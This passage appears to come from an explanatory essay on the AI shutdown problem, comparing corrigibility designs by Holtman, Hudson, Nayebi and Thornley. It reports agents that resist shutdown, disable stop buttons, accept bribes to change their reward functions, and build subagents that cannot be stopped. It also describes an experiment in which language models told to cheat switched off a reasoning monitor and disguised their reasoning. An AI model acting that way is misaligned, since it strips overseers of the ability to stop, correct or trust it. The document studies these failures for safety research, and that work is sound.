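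Soares and colleagues had rejected penalties for tampering because programmers would have to list every form of it. This penalty needs no such list because it depends on how well a shutdown would go, but it covers only what the shutdown goal measures. In the factory, that goal counts finished cars, so the agent has no reason to put a stop function in a subagent that builds only petrol engines. Holtman expects advanced agents to keep control of their subagents anyway, because the agents may want to give them different tasks later.

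The agent must also keep the reward function that contains these corrections. In the 2015 model, nothing can change the utility function because it lies outside the world. Holtman puts the reward function inside the simulated world, and the agent then avoids changes that would alter its later behaviour, but it can still be bribed. When a visitor offered free petrol cars if the agent deleted its compensation term, it refused four cars and accepted six. With a further penalty of 10,000 units for changing its reward function, it refused 5,004 cars and accepted 5,006. A higher penalty would make the agent harder to bribe, but it might then build elaborate defences to protect its reward function from meteorites, or give in to anyone who threatened to alter it.

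Holtman proves that the corrected agent pursues its normal goal until the shutdown button is pressed, and then shuts down. The proof assumes that the agent can preserve its reward function and that the rest of the world doesn't react to which reward function the agent contains. Holtman also reports that a later paper found a case in which an agent met all the formal requirements but was still less corrigible than people would want.

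### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation*, a 2026 paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, starts by letting the agent refuse any shutdown request or change of goal without penalty. The agent then has no reason to use resources to block requests. Hudson next changes the goal so that the agent prefers not to refuse.

Let Q(a, refuse) be the total reward that the agent predicts under its original goal if it takes action a and refuses any request. The new reward is

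R(a, refuse) = Q(a, refuse)
R(a, accept) = Q(a, refuse) + δ

where δ is a small positive bonus. The agent is myopic, meaning that it considers only the reward for its present choice. Since Q already includes predicted future rewards, a myopic agent can still carry out long plans. It gets the bonus for being willing to accept, whether or not a request comes, so it has no reason to provoke one.

Take again the agent that expects 100 units if it keeps running and 20 if it shuts down, and that can give up 10 to disable its button. With an even chance of a request and a bonus of 1, its four options have these values:

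| Option | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Start work and refuse requests | 100 | 100 |
| Start work and accept requests | 60 | 101 |
| Disable the button, then refuse | 90 | 90 |
| Disable the button, then accept | 90 | 91 |

The transformed agent starts work, accepts requests, and has no reason to build the arm in the coin example. If it refused the arm's press after tails, it would carry on and get 0, so the arm is worth 5, the same as watching. The 2015 agent estimates how things probably went if no press came, whereas this one estimates what would follow if it refused. *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals*, Hudson's earlier informal account, warns that the first method can give strange answers when a press is almost certain, because the few worlds without a press are so unusual.

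Hudson calls a goal corrigible if guaranteeing that it would survive requests sent through approved channels would not change the agent's best actions. The main theorem shows that, for any goal that places no value on which goal the agent has, the transformed version is corrigible and earns as much as the original until the first request. This comparison assumes that an action has the same effects whichever of the two goals the agent has. If the agent's goal is sure to survive requests, no other corrigible goal does better when judged by the original goal.

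The transformed agent also lets people interrupt an action it has already begun. Hudson proves that when an agent has a rich enough set of actions, it can have this property only if its goal is "non-consequentialist". Such a goal is myopic, and its reward depends on the present state and the chosen action but not on what happens next. The agent receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so it also can't raise the reward by tampering with its goal. Formally, the agent no longer cares about outcomes, but it still ranks its actions by the outcomes its original goal favours.

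The transformation doesn't make the agent maintain its button. Like the 2015 agent, the transformed agent picks a slightly better plan even if that plan jams the button, and it doesn't replace a worn contact if doing so would reduce Q. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may prevent shutdown by accident, and advises designers to penalize any disruption of the request channel at least slightly.

Hudson's extension for new agents lets the agent refuse requests on behalf of every agent it creates, which removes its reason to create disobedient ones. It also sets a penalty for creating an incorrigible agent that is larger than anything the agent could gain in other ways. The proof assumes a known list of the actions that create incorrigible agents. The penalty covers the construction software only if that software counts as a new agent. If it counts as ordinary software, the agent still saves 1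 unit by making the machinery unstoppable. Hudson doubts that anyone can completely define an agent, but thinks training might teach a system to recognize one.

### What the experiments test

Hudson first trained agents to reach a goal in a grid of tiles. On the way, they crossed two tiles that each had a 90% chance of triggering a shutdown, and they could disable either one by pressing a button. Only one tile sent its shutdown request through an approved channel, and the agents were meant to disable only the other.

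Over 64 training runs, the transformed agents accepted an approved shutdown in 89% of tests with both tiles active, and in 92% when the unapproved tile was already off. Requests came only 90% of the time, so the agents accepted nearly all of them. None of the other four designs exceeded 10%. One of them could not refuse, and when the unapproved tile was off, it in 80% of tests pressed the button that disabled the approved tile. As the theory predicts, forcing the agent to obey made it resist one step earlier. When approved requests were impossible, the transformed agents always reached the goal.

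In a second grid, agents collected fruit, and picking a supervised unripe fruit usually triggered an update that made them avoid unripe fruit. When fruit was scarce, transformed agents accepted 95% of these updates and ordinary agents accepted 5%. A large reward for accepting updates raised the ordinary agents' rate to 74%. Agents that couldn't refuse updates learned to avoid the supervised unripe fruit. When fruit was plentiful, they picked 0.33 supervised unripe fruits per run, compared with 5.15 unsupervised ones.

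The third experiment used three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo, on 64 programming problems that they could pass only by cheating. The prompt told them to cheat and warned that a monitor would read their reasoning and stop their code from running if it detected cheating. When the models could switch the monitor off, they did so 73% of the time on average. When the prompt gave them the transformed goal, the rate fell to 1%. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%, but they cheated as often as before.

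This is weak evidence for the transformation. The new prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor "but without actually disabling" it, so the first result may show only that they follow instructions. The new prompt also left out the original's instruction to avoid being caught, which could explain why the models stopped disguising their reasoning. Nobody trained the models on the new reward. The grid experiments did train on it, but only with small networks and simple tasks.

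In a larger system, the agent has to refuse some real requests during training, or its predictions about refusing may become inaccurate. Hudson conjectures that the rate of refusal could approach zero over time. The critic, the part of the network that predicts Q, might also steer the agent towards actions whose results are easy to predict. To prevent this, Hudson proposes making two critics compete, so that neither benefits from the choice of action.

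The theory also assumes that the agent chooses actions based on what they cause. A commenter on *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals* objected that language models can already follow other decision theories. Hudson expects training to select against this. If it doesn't, Hudson suggests explicitly training for causal reasoning, but worries that the result wouldn't be robust.

### Ranking safety above the task

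Nayebi changes what the agent values instead of compensating it. The agent has five separate utilities, and their weights make the earlier ones dominate the later ones:

1. Deference, which rewards waiting for a person's approval before acting
2. Access to the switch
3. Truthfulness
4. Low impact on the world
5. The task

The utility for the switch penalizes any difference between the probability that the switch works after the agent's action and the probability that it would work if the agent had done nothing. Unstoppable machinery would lower the first probability if the designers count the machinery as part of what the switch must stop. The penalty would then outweigh the 1 unit that the agent saves.

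Taken literally, the rule also penalizes repairs. If the agent replaces the worn contact, the probability that the switch works rises from 50% to 100%, which is as large a change as the drop from 50% to 0% if the agent broke the switch. If the agent does nothing while the contact wears out further, it incurs no penalty, because the wear would have happened anyway. Holtman's agent, by contrast, gave up a car to stop a process that would have spoiled its shutdown behaviour.

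Nayebi proves that, in a single round, the best policy always waits for approval, leaves access to the switch unchanged and tells the truth. If the designers or the training process get the utilities slightly wrong, the probability of failure grows in proportion to the error. For example, if the three safety margins in the theorem are 10 units each and the combined error is 0.05, the probability of failure is at most 3 × (1/10) × 0.05 = 1.5%.

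A further theorem extends the single-round guarantee to agents that act over many rounds and create copies of themselves, again with a bounded probability of violating any safety property. An attacker who modifies the agent can remove these guarantees. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary modified agent will ever become unsafe, though people can still check whether it does so within a limited number of steps.

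This design limits the agent's autonomy. Because the agent waits for approval before every action, it can act only as fast as people approve, and its safety in practice depends on those people noticing when to refuse. Carey raised the same objection to an agent that defers to a person whenever its actions could affect shutdown.

### Why indifference conflicts with good bets

Holtman's agent installs a production line that it will never use because it still acts as if no press will come. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, a LessWrong post, shows that better compensation cannot remove all such mistakes. It considers an agent that should pursue a utility function U and be indifferent to some event, such as a press, and sets two conditions:

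- Weak indifference: if action A has a higher expected U than action B when the event happens, and also when it doesn't, the agent prefers A.
- Sane pure bets: if A and B make the event equally likely and A has a higher expected U overall, the agent prefers A.

An agent that breaks the first condition may give up utility in both cases just to change the chance of the event. One that breaks the second makes poor choices even when they don't affect the event.

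In the post's example, Northland and Southland are at war, and the agent can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier persuades people to surrender, so the country he visits has only a 10% chance of winning. He charges a fee of 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he visits.

| Courier goes to | Bet on | U if Northland wins | U if Southland wins | Chance Northland wins | Expected U |
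|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 90% | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 90% | 0.8 |

Sane pure bets requires the agent to prefer the second row to the first, because 0.8 is more than 0.1 and the chance of winning is the same. Weak indifference requires it to prefer the third row to the second, because the third gives 0.1 more whoever wins. By the same reasoning, it must prefer the fourth row to the third and the first to the fourth. These preferences form a cycle, so no agent with consistent preferences can meet both conditions here. The post argues that the same conflict can arise for any utility function that distinguishes between outcomes.

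The 2015 agent doesn't bet sensibly on whether someone will press its shutdown button. It would accept a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if someone does, even if a press is very likely. The corrigibility transformation only partly fixes this problem. A transformed agent bets sensibly on whether a shutdown request will come, because refusing a request doesn't stop it from arriving. But it would accept any odds on a bet that it will still be running tomorrow, because it values the bet as if it will refuse to stop.

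Designers may be willing to give up sane pure bets in some cases. A commenter on the post imagines an AI meant to make people more intelligent. It can run careful studies, or release a virus that works sooner and makes people love the AI and never want to shut it down. If a press is equally unlikely under both plans, an agent that satisfies sane pure bets will prefer the virus. The commenter prefers a causal rule like Olah and Taylor's, but with weights that the designers fix in advance. Fixing the weights avoids the search for a matching q, but the commenter hasn't proved that a self-modifying agent would keep the rule.

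### Which assumptions a predictor avoids

Thornley's first theorem, that an agent with a preference about its button will interfere with it, also relies on conditions that seem harmless. For example, the agent's preference between two options must not depend on which other options are available, and the agent must take its own later choices into account when it plans. An agent that reliably leaves its button alone has to violate at least one condition in the theorems. Thornley suggests asking, for each condition, whether developers could train a useful agent to violate it and whether this would help. On a first look, no condition clearly meets both tests.

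One possibility is an agent that has no preference between a short run and a long one, without being indifferent between them. An indifferent agent would prefer the long run if it gained even the smallest extra benefit. An agent with what Thornley calls a preferential gap may still have no preference. In a later design, Thornley has the agent compare only histories of the same length, so that it won't give anything up to extend its running time. Hudson objects that this can reduce performance, and that the agent treats surviving a shutdown command as certain even when the chance is tiny.

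A goal-free predictor avoids all three theorems because it has no preferences about outcomes. It does not prefer the button pressed or unpressed, so the first theorem gives no reason to expect it to interfere. Under the second theorem, an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference, but a predictor can be useful without one. The third concerns agents that accept a loss now for a later benefit, and a predictor seeks no later benefit.

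The predictor also avoids the circle in the courier example because it doesn't choose a row. It can fill in the table's probabilities and payoffs, but someone still has to send the courier. A person who picks the highest expected profit gives up 0.1, whichever side wins, to influence the war, and one who refuses has to accept a worse bet. If people hand the decision to a program, its designers face the same conflict. Because it doesn't choose actions, a predictor also can't run a factory or a construction site by itself, which is the ability the repairs try to keep.

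Designers could combine the two approaches. The critic in Hudson's design is already a predictor, since it estimates what would follow if the agent took an action and refused all requests. A goal-free predictor could make these estimates without a motive to steer the agent towards predictable results. The agent that acted on them would still not replace the worn contact unless the designers gave it a reason to.
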